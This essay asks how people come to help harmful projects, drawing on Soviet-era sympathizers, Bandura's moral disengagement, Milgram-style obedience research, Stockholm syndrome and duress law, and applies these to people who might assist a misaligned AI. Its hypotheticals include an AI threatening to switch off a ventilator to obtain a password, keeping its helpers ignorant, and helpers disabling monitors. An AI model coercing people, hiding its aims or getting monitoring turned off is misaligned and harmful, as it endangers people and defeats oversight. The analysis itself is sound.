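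That September the Soviet authorities let Duranty tour Ukraine and the North Caucasus, which they had closed to foreign reporters. Afterwards he told William Strang, a diplomat at the British embassy, that the population had fallen by 4 to 5 million in Ukraine and by 3 million in the North Caucasus and Lower Volga. He thought it "quite possible" that 10 million people had died, directly or indirectly, from lack of food. Strang reported this in a dispatch of September 26, which Kurlak and Terlecky reprint. In July, Strang had called the 10 million figure "fantastic", and it is higher than Penner's range. In print, Duranty wrote that hard conditions had "decimated the peasantry", but he left out the number. Eugene Lyons, another American correspondent, remembered that Duranty gave large figures freely over dinner but never put them in his articles.

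Duranty's private estimate is damning, but it came six months after his article about Jones, so it can't show what he knew when he wrote the article. However, in December 1932 he had already told an American diplomat in Paris that he was deeply pessimistic about the food supply, and the article itself says he believed Jones about the villages without bread because he "knew it to be correct". A letter he wrote to a fellow journalist on June 23, 1933 suggests that he may have believed his own denials. In it he called the famine "mostly bunk", except perhaps in Kazakhstan and one other region. He had less reason to lie to a colleague than to his readers, though he had already told this colleague the same thing and may not have wanted to take it back.

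Mace found that in 1931 Duranty told an American diplomat in Berlin that his official dispatches always gave the Soviet government's opinion and not his own. Duranty said the *Times* and the Soviet authorities had agreed to this. The newspaper never printed a warning to readers about it.

Critics have called for years for Duranty's 1932 Pulitzer Prize to be revoked. The Pulitzer Prize Board's *Statement on Walter Duranty's 1932 Prize* (2003) declined to do so, finding that the winning articles fell seriously short but that there was no "clear and convincing evidence of deliberate deception". All 13 articles date from 1931, so the decision doesn't cover anything he wrote about the famine. In a report that appeared on the History News Network, the historian Mark von Hagen was very critical of Duranty's work, but he also thought that two biographies of Duranty read like character assassinations.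 The dispatches and diplomatic papers are therefore safer evidence than Duranty's reputation.

### Shaw and the Webbs

Shaw visited Moscow in July 1931, more than a year before the famine was at its worst. At a banquet for his 75th birthday, he joked that friends had loaded him with tinned food for the journey and that he had thrown it out of the train in Poland. Muggeridge notes in *The Thirties* that food was already seriously short and that some of this privileged audience were on short rations. The United Press Association's *Russia is All Right!* reported that Shaw, back in London, predicted Russia would be a "roaring success" and urged other countries to follow its example.

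Shaw could plead ignorance in 1931, since his hosts fed him well and chose what he saw. The letter to the *Manchester Guardian* that he signed in March 1933 is harder to excuse. In it, he and twenty other visitors to the Soviet Union dismissed talk of starvation as slander and said they had seen no privation of the kind that people in capitalist countries took for granted. Shaw had not been back since 1931, so he had no first-hand knowledge of conditions that winter. According to the Grey River Argus' *Russian Famine* (1933), Jones reported later that month that Shaw was the most hated man in Russia after Stalin because he had said food was plentiful there.

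Correcting Shaw's facts might not have changed his mind, because he may have been wrong about the food and still have approved of the government that took it. In the preface to his play *On the Rocks*, he argued that a civilized state must be prepared to kill people who will not fit into it, and he defended the Soviet secret police. He also called Hitler "a very able man", and Sedov (1933) mocked him for it that December in *Another “Friend” of the Soviet Union*.

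The Webbs were more earnest. They visited in 1932 and published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* in 1935, removing the question mark from the title for the 1937 edition. Their huge survey relied heavily on official documents. They doubted that the food shortage amounted to a famine, and they blamed it largely on peasants who had refused to sow or harvest.

By then the Webbs had heard a good deal of evidence against their view, some of it from Malcolm Muggeridge, who had married Beatrice Webb's niece. He had been the *Manchester Guardian*'s Moscow correspondent, and the newspaper had printed his eyewitness account of the famine in March 1933. Two of the Moscow trials had also taken place. The Webbs became more certain as this evidence accumulated, which is hard to explain as an innocent mistake.

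### Davies at the trials

Joseph Davies was a successful trial lawyer with no diplomatic experience when President Franklin D. Roosevelt sent him to Moscow. He arrived just before the second trial and attended every session. He later published his dispatches, letters and diary entries in *Mission to Moscow* (Davies, 1942), so we can follow his reasoning.

In February 1937 Davies told Washington that he had "grave doubts" about the confessions. The defendants had all confessed after long imprisonment without outside contact, and the police might have threatened them or their families. The prosecution relied on some documents that it never produced. But the defendants testified calmly and in detail, and sometimes seemed to surprise one another. Davies thought that inventing their testimony would have taken "the creative genius of a Shakespeare". He reluctantly concluded that there had been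 a widespread conspiracy against the government.

Davies's own staff could have told him more about the trials. George Kennan, who interpreted for him at that trial, wrote a memorandum four days before Davies's dispatch calling the evidence for an international conspiracy very shaky, although he assumed the defendants had done something to deserve punishment. Loy Henderson, who had watched the first trial, compared the prosecutor to a circus director with well-trained seals. Charles Bohlen attended the third trial and later called the trials "complete frame-ups". All three spoke Russian and had specialized in the Soviet Union, while Davies judged the witnesses as he would have in an American courtroom.

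Davies reported that nearly every foreign diplomat he had spoken to believed there was a plot, and The Spectator's *The Moscow Trials* (1938) found some of the evidence at the third trial hard to reject. But that trial also gave new reasons for suspicion. Time's *Lined With Despair* reported that the party newspaper *Pravda* had announced in advance that all 21 defendants would die. Nikolai Krestinsky, a former diplomat whom Davies knew, briefly withdrew his confession in open court. The police arrested the *New York Times* bureau's Soviet translator while he was taking notes, and US State Department records show that American diplomats raised the arrest with the Soviet foreign minister. Davies cabled home that the evidence justified the treason verdicts "beyond a reasonable doubt", at least for the political defendants.

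In 1941 Davies gave up his remaining doubts about the Moscow trials. Three days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, someone in a Chicago audience asked him about traitors working for Hitler inside Russia. "There aren't any – they shot them," he answered. He reread his papers and decided that the trials had exposed a real German network. But the absence of traitors in 1941 was also what he would have seen if the defendants had been innocent. Davies quoted Krestinsky's confession without mentioning that he had withdrawn it. He also wrote that the police arrested the army's leaders shortly after the third trial, although a firing squad had shot them nine months before it began.

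### People who looked

Jones was in the Soviet Union for about three weeks. He visited twelve collective farms on foot, and on a train he threw a crust of bread into a spittoon and watched a peasant fish it out and eat it. Muggeridge bought a ticket to Kiev without asking permission, traveled on to Rostov, and sent his articles out in a diplomatic bag. Both men could be wrong about details. According to Mace, Jones took much of his account from correspondents and diplomats in Moscow, which makes him a weaker eyewitness but also suggests that those correspondents knew about the famine. Muggeridge recalled that everyone he talked to in Moscow knew about it.

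Lyons later admitted that the American reporters had helped to discredit Jones. They needed the Soviet censor's goodwill to cover the upcoming trial of some British engineers, so they met the censor in a hotel room and worked out how to word a denial. Lyons wrote that they conceded "enough to soothe our consciences", but in phrases that made Jones out to be a liar.

The novelist André Gide had as much reason as anyone to stay loyal to the Soviet Union. His hosts treated him lavishly when he visited in 1936. Friends urged him not to publish his criticisms while the Soviets were arming the Spanish Republic, but he published them that year.

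Outsiders could also check the claims made at the trials. In April 1937 a commission under the American philosopher John Dewey questioned Trotsky in Mexico, and it later found him and his son not guilty. A group that defended Trotsky had set up the commission, which was a good reason to examine its findings closely, but some of the evidence didn't depend on his word. One defendant had testified that he flew to Oslo in December 1935 to meet Trotsky. During the trial, a Norwegian newspaper reported that no foreign aircraft had landed at the airfield that December.

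### Five arguments

The sympathizers' arguments fall into five types. Several of the examples come from Louis Fischer, who wrote for *The Nation* and had been devoted to Soviet communism since 1920.

| Argument | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't happening | Fischer told students in California, "There is no starvation in Russia" | Anyone who visits the villages can refute it |
| The victims or saboteurs caused it | Fischer blamed nationalist "wreckers", and Duranty an executed agriculture official | Fischer himself wrote that peasants left grain to rot because the state would have confiscated it |
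| It is the price of progress | Duranty wrote that "you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs" | The government was exporting grain that could have fed people |
| Others are as bad or worse | Shaw and his co-signers pointed to hardship under capitalism | Hardship in Britain doesn't feed anyone in Ukraine |
| Criticism helps the enemy | Fischer said reports of famine were meant to spoil Soviet-American relations | This may be true of an accurate report |

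Duranty's reply to Jones contains all five explanations. He denied the famine, blamed saboteurs, and said that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. He also compared the Bolsheviks to First World War generals who ordered costly attacks to impress their superiors, and complained that false predictions of Soviet collapse had done "incalculable harm".

He had a point about the false predictions. Foreign newspapers had reported Bolshevik defeats and a Moscow mutiny that never happened. In 1935, William Randolph Hearst's newspapers also ran a story that misdated the famine of 1932–33 to 1934. Fischer had been in Ukraine in 1934 and could say that he had seen no famine there. Duranty and Fischer treated this history of false reports as a reason to dismiss the next one, when it was a good reason to check it.

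How someone's arguments change can reveal more than any one of them. If he keeps an opinion after giving up every reason he gave for it, he probably holds it for some other reason. In the spring of 1933 Fischer said there was no starvation. By 1935, when a colleague challenged him about the famine, he answered that history can be cruel, that the peasants had fought collectivization, and that "The government won." He no longer denied the famine, but he still defended the government.

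### Why they believed it

Historians have offered several explanations. Caute saw the sympathizers as heirs of the Enlightenment, whose belief in reason and progress drew them to a government that claimed to plan a whole society scientifically. This view gave his 1973 book its subtitle, "Postscript to the Enlightenment", as *Ambiguities of Fellow Travelling* (1989), a review of the later edition, notes. It fits the Webbs very well but not Duranty, who had few illusions about the Soviet government.

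The sociologist Paul Hollander put more weight on alienation. In *Political Pilgrims* (1981) he argued that intellectuals who had turned against their own societies went looking for a better one, and that their hosts exploited this with flattery and carefully managed tours. The Depression gave them good reason to feel alienated. But Muggeridge also arrived as an admirer, and Gide received lavish hospitality, yet both became critics. Davies believed the verdicts in the second trial without being alienated from America, and he came out of it praising the American right to counsel and presumption of innocence.

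Since the archives opened, historians have also been able to study the Soviet hosts. Ludmila Stern and Michael David-Fox used the files of VOKS, the agency that looked after foreign intellectuals, and they describe an exchange. Soviet officials wanted respectable foreigners to endorse their achievements, and the visitors wanted an audience, influence or a part in a great experiment. This explains better than simple trickery why clever people cooperated, though it doesn't show how much any one visitor had noticed.

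Two memoirs describe something very like the self-deception of an engineer who explains away an AI's warning signs. The writer Arthur Koestler, then a communist, saw starving children from a train in Ukraine. He later wrote, in a passage John Gray quotes in the New Statesman, of an "inner censor" that kept such scenes out of sympathizers' accounts. Fischer, who eventually broke with the Soviet Union and admitted that millions had died, recalled wondering at the time whether he was "glorifying steel and kilowatts and forgetting the human being". Both men wrote after changing sides and may have remembered themselves too favorably.

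Some people kept quiet about the famine for reasons other than sympathy. In 1934 Laurence Collier of the British Foreign Office noted that his government had information about the famine but did not want to publish it, because the Soviet government would resent that.

### Who was deceived and who knew

The archives settled what the Soviet government did, but not what its admirers thought. The best evidence of their thinking is a comparison of what each person said in public and in private.

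Duranty almost certainly knew about the famine by September 1933, because a diplomat wrote down his estimate of the death toll within days of hearing it. He probably knew in March 1933 too, though this is less certain, mainly because of the "mostly bunk" letter. He at least knew that peasants had no bread and that many were dying, and he chose words that hid how bad it was. He also had a lot to lose by offending the Soviet state, which, according to Gray, provided him with a large apartment, a car and fine meals. He therefore fits Hoover's category of opportunists, who helped in return for favors, better than that of fellow travelers.

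The evidence is fairly strong that the Webbs deceived themselves. They stood to gain nothing they needed, they seem to have believed what they published, and they had an eyewitness in the family. Official documents also misled them, but they were experienced researchers who had chosen to rely on those documents.

The Soviet government partly deceived Davies, and he partly deceived himself. He was probably sincere, since his diary and his letters to his daughter said much the same as his reports to Washington. The Soviet government had staged the trials to convince people like him, and other diplomats also believed the trials were genuine. Yet he had listed the right doubts, and three experts on his staff shared them. He more likely deceived himself in 1941, when he reread the evidence wanting Americans to trust a new ally.

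**Shaw** is the hardest to judge. His hosts deceived him in 1931, but by 1933 he was vouching for claims he had made no effort to check. He may have deceived himself about the famine, or he may not have cared whether what he said was true. His praise for other ruthless governments suggests that the facts mattered less to him than to the Webbs, but he joked so much that it is risky to infer a settled belief from anything he said.

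## How people justify helping a harmful project

A person who suspects that an AI is doing harm can keep helping it without denying the facts if he persuades himself that his help isn't wrong. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that people usually keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. But self-condemnation isn't automatic, and Bandura describes eight ways people prevent it by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, the harm or the victims.

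| What changes | Mechanism | What the person does | What someone helping a misaligned AI might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "This system will cure diseases, so every delay costs lives." |
| The act | Euphemistic labeling | Gives it a harmless name | "I didn't turn off the monitor, I reduced friction." |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "Our competitors let their systems do far more than this." |
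| Their own part | Displacement of responsibility | Assigns the decision to an authority | "The agent gave the instruction, and I carried it out." |
| Their own part | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over a group | "There were 150 of us mailing phones." |
| The harm | Disregarding or distorting consequences | Ignores, minimizes or disbelieves it | "Nobody has shown me a single person who got hurt." |
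| The victims | Dehumanization | Denies them human qualities | "They're just rows in a database." |
| The victims | Attribution of blame | Says they brought it on themselves | "A bank with passwords like that was asking for it." |

Bandura thinks the three ways of making the act look better are together the most powerful, because they can make a person proud of something he would otherwise be ashamed of. Duranty's remark about omelettes and eggs was a moral justification.

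People often justify harmful work in several ways at once. Bandura describes Terpil, an American weapons dealer who supplied dictators with assassination equipment through his firm, Intercontinental Technology. Terpil spoke of filling "consumer needs" and deliberately avoided learning what his customers did with their purchases. He said he couldn't have been in the business if he thought about the consequences all the time.

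A sentence from the table may be true, so saying it doesn't prove that the speaker has disengaged. If a manager did approve the AI's access, an engineer who says so is naming someone who shares the responsibility. The judge should check whether the claim is true, and then how much of the speaker's conduct it explains. The manager's approval may explain why the engineer granted the access on Monday, but not why he renewed it on Thursday after reading an alarming log.

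### Execution teams and office workers

For *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo compared three groups of prison staff in three Southern US states: members of execution teams, staff who comforted the families of the victims and of the condemned prisoner, and guards with no part in executions. The researchers interviewed nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff*. La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables* reports that the researchers asked people how far they agreed with 19 statements, one of which was that murderers have forfeited the right to live.

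The execution teams were the most willing to justify the killing, disown responsibility for it and dehumanize the prisoners. The support teams rejected these views even more firmly than the uninvolved guards did.

Prisons also divide the work of an execution into small tasks, which makes it easy for staff to disown responsibility. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes a team in which each member straps down a different part of the prisoner's body. A guard at San Quentin who had strapped down legs at 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner." Another man said, "It affected me that it didn't affect me," troubled by how quickly the work had stopped bothering him.

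The comparison doesn't show that the job produced these attitudes, since people who already believed that murderers deserve to die may have been more willing to join. Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. This suggests that the job has some effect, but the same pattern could appear if the staff who minded most quit.

Disengagement doesn't always last, either. NPR (2022) interviewed 26 people whose work had involved them in more than 200 executions, many of them with little choice. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties* reports that 16 of them had participated in executions, and that none of those 16 supported the death penalty afterwards. People who agree to discuss such work with a reporter may be unusually troubled by it, so the two groups of interviews don't contradict each other.

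*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) pooled research on moral disengagement at work. Employees who disengaged more also committed more misconduct and were less likely to notice that they faced a moral question. They expected to feel less guilt, but reported more guilt and shame after the misconduct, so a helper's remorse is poor evidence that he never made excuses.

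The link between moral disengagement, or excusing harmful conduct, and actual wrongdoing is too weak to identify wrongdoers. *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* combined 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18 and found a correlation of 0.28 between disengagement and aggression. Disengagement therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in aggression (0.28 squared). Judging young people by the excuses they make would wrongly flag many who behave well and miss many who are aggressive.

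### Leaving the cheating to a machine

People also cheat more when they can get an AI to do it without spelling out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report the results of ten die rolls. Each roll paid one cent per point reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and reporting all sixes would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

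| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who cheated by writing rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the roll was a one. With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the method to the machine. In a second experiment with 801 participants, those assigned to the machine conditions could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates.

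The 15% figure exaggerates the effect somewhat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also analyzed the reported rolls, and their main findings held.

Vague instructions seem to matter more to the cheating than the use of a machine does. When another 390 people wrote instructions in plain language, the researchers found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from other people.

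**These experiments test people who use an AI rather than people who serve one.** Participants gave the instructions and the machine followed them, so the results apply most directly to someone like Krook's user, who told an agent to make him lots of money and didn't ask how.

In a part of the research closer to a helper's position, Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to people who would earn more by following them. These people obeyed only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible in the die game and a similar game about taxes. Four AI models obeyed about 95% of them in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. The human helpers were taking orders from other humans, and for small sums, but their refusals still give an AI one more reason to keep its helpers ignorant.

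### Taking orders from a robot or a chatbot

Most research on obedience goes back to Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s told volunteers at Yale to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 65% of the volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports that only some of Milgram's 24 versions produced a clear majority who obeyed, so 65% isn't a general rate of obedience. *Manufacturing Pessimism* adds that he seems to have adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance.

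Science in Poland describes a shorter version, with ten buttons, in which a robot gave the orders to one group and a human gave them to another. In each group, 90% pressed every button and two people withdrew, so each had only about 20 people, too few to rule out a sizable difference in obedience to robots and humans. The participants also knew that people had set up the study, so they may have been obeying the researchers behind the robot.

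In *When Humans Obey AI*, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experimenter and told people to cheat at a die-roll task. Those who scored higher on a ten-item scale of obedience to AI cheated more. The scale helps predict who will obey an AI, but not how many people will. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable and to show more of traits such as narcissism. The researchers propose that some people obey because they are submissive, while others exploit the AI's authority for their own ends. When someone in the second group says "the AI told me to", he may be using the instruction as permission for something he already wanted to do.

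*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments on whether people comply with robots, and the results conflict. In one, people protested more when a robot rather than a human asked them to keep doing a tedious task. Two others differ on whether giving a robot more authority makes people more likely to comply. None of this research shows how people would respond to an AI that asked for help over months and paid them for it.

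### Is the conscience off, or on the project's side?

Milgram thought that his volunteers had come to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter. Bandura similarly interprets the results as displacement of responsibility, and points out that Milgram told people he took full responsibility for the consequences. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. In their account, which they call engaged followership, people were still using their moral judgment, and carried on because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile.

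Milgram's own variations don't settle the dispute. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) lists several. Full obedience fell to about 47% when he moved the experiment from Yale to a run-down office, and to about zero when two experimenters disagreed. Haslam and Reicher can say that research in a shabby office looks less like important science, and that quarreling scientists give participants no clear cause to serve. Bandura can say that it is harder to pass responsibility to an authority that looks dubious or contradicts itself.

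When volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments hesitated, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order. The last, "You have no other choice, you must go on," was the most like an order. In psychologist Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, nobody who heard that prompt continued. This counts against the idea that people simply obey, although only the most reluctant volunteers heard the fourth prompt. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague later avoided that problem by giving different people different prompts during an unpleasant online task, and found that appeals to science kept people going better than orders did.

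Bandura accepts part of this. He observes that a functionary who felt no responsibility at all would work only when told to, and that the most effective ones take their duties seriously but feel no responsibility for the harm. The two accounts may also apply to different people. *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* (2026) pooled 410 studies of employees who do wrong to benefit their employer, with 140,808 participants in total. Identification with the organization better explained wrongdoing by employees who were drawn to their employer, while moral disengagement better explained wrongdoing by employees whose employer put them under stress.

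If Haslam and Reicher are right, a fellow traveler is already partly an ally. The engineer who explains away each warning would be helping because he believes in the project, not silencing his conscience to keep his job. He might work nights without anyone asking.

But it matters which project he believes in. Milgram's volunteers identified with science rather than with giving people electric shocks. The engineer may be devoted to his company's plan to build a safe and useful system. A misaligned AI would ruin that plan, so this loyalty wouldn't make him its ally. The woman who spreads her chatbot's texts is closer to being an ally because her loyalty is to the AI, though even she may not share its aim.

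Helpers who rely on excuses are likely to do little more than the AI asks, while those who identify with the project are likely to volunteer and improvise when nobody is watching. An experiment by Bandura and two colleagues suggests how to stop the first group. Participants could punish other people's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. They punished more harshly when they decided as a group, and when the researchers had described the others as like animals. Participants who were personally responsible, and had heard the others described in human terms, rejected punishment and rarely made excuses. So an employer might stop an excuse-maker by putting his name on the decision and showing him who could get hurt. That will do less to stop a believer, who is already proud to put his name to it. He needs evidence that the AI is working against the cause he thinks he is serving.

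### Whether the excuse comes before the act

Bandura thinks that people usually justify harmful conduct to themselves before they act. The experiments partly support him. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to the dial or the rules before anyone had cheated, so the easier excuse must have caused some of the extra cheating. But this doesn't show that people justified the cheating to themselves beforehand.

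Surveys are less helpful, because a person who has already done wrong has a reason to agree with excuses for it. Bandura's questionnaire for children, quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Disengagement*, includes an item on whether people who are careless with their things are at fault if someone steals them. A child may agree because he is tempted to steal or because he already has. The same notes describe a study that found more moral disengagement and more support for military force among Americans after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Here too, people might have adopted the justification first, or supported force first and then found reasons for it.

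When someone helps repeatedly, the excuse they give themselves for one favor can also make the next one easier. Bandura describes moral disengagement as gradual. A San Quentin guard used to think about the executions when he got home, but eventually "it was just another job".

Researchers could learn more by recording people's justifications before they have a chance to do wrong, and again afterwards. A judge has to rely on dated records. If an engineer wrote to a friend on Tuesday that "everyone cuts corners on monitoring" and switched off the monitor on Wednesday, the excuse came before the act. If a software maintainer says he approved a change because a security scan found nothing, but the scan ran the next day, the scan result can't have been his reason. An excuse that first appears once an investigation begins, or that changes each time investigators refute it, probably also came after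 the act.

People don't usually justify something unless they see that it needs justifying, so an excuse made before the act is evidence that the person suspected something at the time. An excuse made afterwards may show only what he has learned since. A courier who reads in the newspaper that his package was part of a plot may say, "If I hadn't carried it, someone else would have." He may have been a dupe when he carried it, even though he now sounds like a fellow traveler.

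## Whether the help was freely given

A helper who says she had no choice may be making an excuse, or she may be right. Someone can understand exactly what an AI is doing and help it anyway because refusing would put her child's life at risk. Courts treat coercion as a separate question from what she knew. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), Keshia Dixon had lied on forms to buy guns at two gun shows. She said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she didn't buy them. The US Supreme Court held that such a threat could excuse her but didn't disprove that she knew she was breaking the law.

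Coercion can also produce loyal feelings. *SPECTRA*, a study of relational violence in India, draws on the psychiatrist Judith Herman's account of captivity, in which a person under long coercion can come to adapt to the abuser's demands "willingly and even gratefully". So if a helper praises the AI, a judge still has to ask what would have happened to her if she had refused.

### Six days in a Stockholm bank

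Loyalty to a captor is popularly called Stockholm syndrome. On August 23, 1973, Jan-Erik Olsson fired a submachine gun into the air in a bank on Norrmalmstorg, a square in central Stockholm, and took four employees hostage. He demanded that the police bring him Clark Olofsson, a famous bank robber, from prison, and they agreed.

Radiolab's *How Stockholm Stuck* (2024) reports that the hostages then went to the bathroom one at a time, out of the gunmen's sight, and walked back past police officers to the vault. Kristin Enmark, who was 23, called the prime minister, Olof Palme, and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. In a radio interview quoted by The Journal, she said of the two men, "I trust them completely," and added that it was the police she feared. When the siege ended after six days, the hostages hugged and kissed the robbers goodbye.

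Nils Bejerot, the psychiatrist advising the police, called this "Norrmalmstorg syndrome" without having examined the hostages. According to The New World's *The bank robbery that created Stockholm Syndrome 50 years on*, Enmark had criticized him on the radio, and he had refused to speak to her during the siege. She and another hostage refused to meet him afterwards. Bejerot had also wanted the robbers and hostages to bond. David King, who wrote a book about the siege, told Radiolab that when the police locked them in the vault together, Bejerot hoped Olsson would come to see the hostages as human beings. King credits the phrase "Stockholm syndrome" to Harvey Schlossberg, a New York detective who taught police officers not to trust hostages.

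Although the hostages needed rescuing only because Olsson was holding them, Enmark had good reasons to distrust the police. Officers had tried to creep into the bank and shoot Olsson. They had also mistaken him for another man and sent in a 16-year-old boy with no connection to him, and Olsson fired at the boy. After Enmark's radio interview, the police drilled through the vault's ceiling while Olsson had nooses around the hostages' necks, then pumped in tear gas. These later actions can't explain what she said in the interview, but they suggest that she had judged the danger well.

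Enmark may have offered to leave with the robbers to protect another hostage's children. Some forty years later, she told the therapist Allan Wade that she had overheard the other hostage, Birgitta, telling her husband what to give their daughters for dinner. Wade asked whether she had been protecting the girls by protecting their mother, and Enmark answered, "I had a purpose." It was a leading question, but her answer is plausible. Concern for the others might also explain the trips to the bathroom, since any hostage who ran would have left three colleagues with an armed man. In a passage quoted by The Manila Times (2023), Enmark writes that Olofsson promised to keep her safe and that "I decided to believe him", as people sometimes do when they can't check a promise.

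Salon's *Is Stockholm syndrome real?* (2017) reports that years later Enmark had a relationship with one of the robbers, which fits this account less well. The relationship may point to real affection, though not necessarily that she felt it in the vault. Salon also reports that she refused to testify against the robbers, but King read the whole court transcript and found that the hostages did testify.

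### How common is it?

The main psychiatric manuals have never listed Stockholm syndrome as a disorder. In 2008 Namnyak and colleagues searched four research databases and found only 12 papers that met their criteria, mostly reports of single cases. None offered a validated way to diagnose it. They found four features shared by five famous cases, but warned that the similarity might reflect which stories get published.

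The often-cited FBI figure that 8% of hostages develop Stockholm syndrome comes from a 1999 article in the FBI's bulletin about a database of more than 1,200 hostage and barricade incidents. Reportedly, 92% of victims showed no sign of the syndrome. The other 8% included people who had shown only hostility to the police, usually because negotiations were slow. Without them, the figure is 5%.

Favaro, Colombo and Santonastaso (2000), in *The effects of trauma among kidnap victims in Sardinia, Italy*, found the syndrome in half of the 24 people they interviewed. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 29% and 71%, but even 29% is far above the 8% from the FBI's database. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the database holds reports from law enforcement, while the Italian researchers questioned the victims themselves. Kidnappings for ransom can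 also last for months, whereas many sieges end in hours. Neither figure is a basis for predicting how many people would side with an AI that had power over them.

### Identification with the aggressor

Psychoanalysts had described something similar decades before the siege. In 1932 the Hungarian analyst Sándor Ferenczi argued that abused children can be so frightened that they give up their own will, guess what the abuser wants and provide it. They may even take on the guilt the abuser ought to feel. In *The Ego and the Mechanisms of Defence* (1936), Anna Freud used the phrase "identification with the aggressor" differently, to describe how people can feel braver by imitating what they fear rather than obeying it. One of her examples is a girl who was afraid of meeting a ghost in a dark hall and got across by pretending to be the ghost.

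Bruno Bettelheim applied the idea to adults. The Nazis had imprisoned him in Dachau and Buchenwald in 1938 and 1939, and in a 1943 article he claimed that long-term prisoners came to resemble their guards. He wrote that these prisoners copied the guards' way of speaking and tried to get pieces of the guards' old uniforms.

In *The Survivor* (1976), the literary scholar Terrence Des Pres objected that Bettelheim had overlooked how much prisoners helped one another and resisted while pretending to obey. What Bettelheim saw also has simpler explanations. A prisoner might have worn a guard's old jacket because it was warm, and one whom the guards had put in charge of others might have been harsh for fear of losing his position. An observer who sees only behavior can't easily tell identification with the guards from fear.

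### Appeasement

In 2023 the psychologist Rebecca Bailey and colleagues proposed replacing the term "Stockholm syndrome" with "appeasement". On their account, a captive may seem emotionally close to a captor because she is trying to calm him and stay alive. Elizabeth Smart, who was kidnapped in Utah in 2002, describes her own captivity this way. She discusses the idea with Bailey in the Elizabeth Smart Foundation's *Fight, Flight, Freeze, or Appease*. In an interview quoted by LADbible, she recalled thinking that if her captors liked her, "maybe they won't want to kill me".

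The forensic psychologist Amy Grubb compares survivors to police negotiators in the University of Gloucestershire's *‘Stockholm Syndrome’ label unfairly blames survivors*. Negotiators also listen to hostage-takers, build trust with them and try to keep them calm, but nobody concludes from this that the negotiators have changed sides.

The biology behind the proposal is in dispute. Bailey and colleagues rely on polyvagal theory, which explains social behavior partly through the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart and other organs. Thirty-nine experts reject the theory's main claims about anatomy and evolution in *Why The Polyvagal Theory Is Untenable* (2026). Stephen Porges, who devised the theory and helped write the appeasement proposal, defends the theory in *When a Critique Becomes Untenable*. But a frightened person can try to please her captor whichever side is right.

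A more serious problem is that a judge can explain away any loyal act as "appeasement." Stockholm syndrome, the older label, implies that captives became attached to their captors, but the newer label can make it too easy to assume that this never happens. Radiolab's reporter started out believing the syndrome was a lie, then met people who really had felt attached to someone who abused them.

### When the law excuses a threatened person

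The legal defense is called duress. The details vary, but courts in England and the United States typically ask whether:

1. someone threatened to kill or seriously injure the defendant or another person;
2. the harm would have followed immediately or very soon;
3. the defendant had no reasonable way to escape or get help;
4. a reasonably firm person would also have given in;
5. the defendant had not carelessly got into the situation, for example by joining a violent gang.

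The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, is more flexible about timing and relies mainly on the fourth question.

In *R v Howe* (1987), Britain's highest court refused to allow duress as a defense to murder, even for an accomplice who did not do the killing. Most American states also exclude murder from the defense, though the Model Penal Code does not. So in England, a technician who helped an AI kill someone because the AI had threatened his family could be guilty of murder.

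Whether someone could have gone to the police depends partly on whether the police could be trusted. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), a taxi driver from Bogotá flew to Los Angeles with 129 balloons of cocaine in his stomach. He said traffickers had threatened to kill his wife and small child and were watching him, and that he believed they paid the local police. The trial judge refused to let him argue duress, ruling that the danger wasn't immediate and that he could have escaped. An appeals court disagreed and said a jury should decide.

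### Threat, dependence and attachment

Suppose an AI controls a hospital's equipment and tells a technician that it will switch off his mother's ventilator in five minutes unless he gives it his password. This threat meets the usual legal test for duress. If the AI threatens to harm her next month, he has time to warn someone, although doing so may be dangerous if the AI reads his messages. If it threatens only to reveal his affair, he has no legal defense, because courts don't count damage to a reputation as serious injury. An employer could still blame him less than someone who sold the password.

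A court might doubt that an AI, which is not a legal person, can make a threat in the legal sense. That may not matter much in England, where the law also recognizes "duress of circumstances", in which the danger doesn't have to come from anyone's demand.

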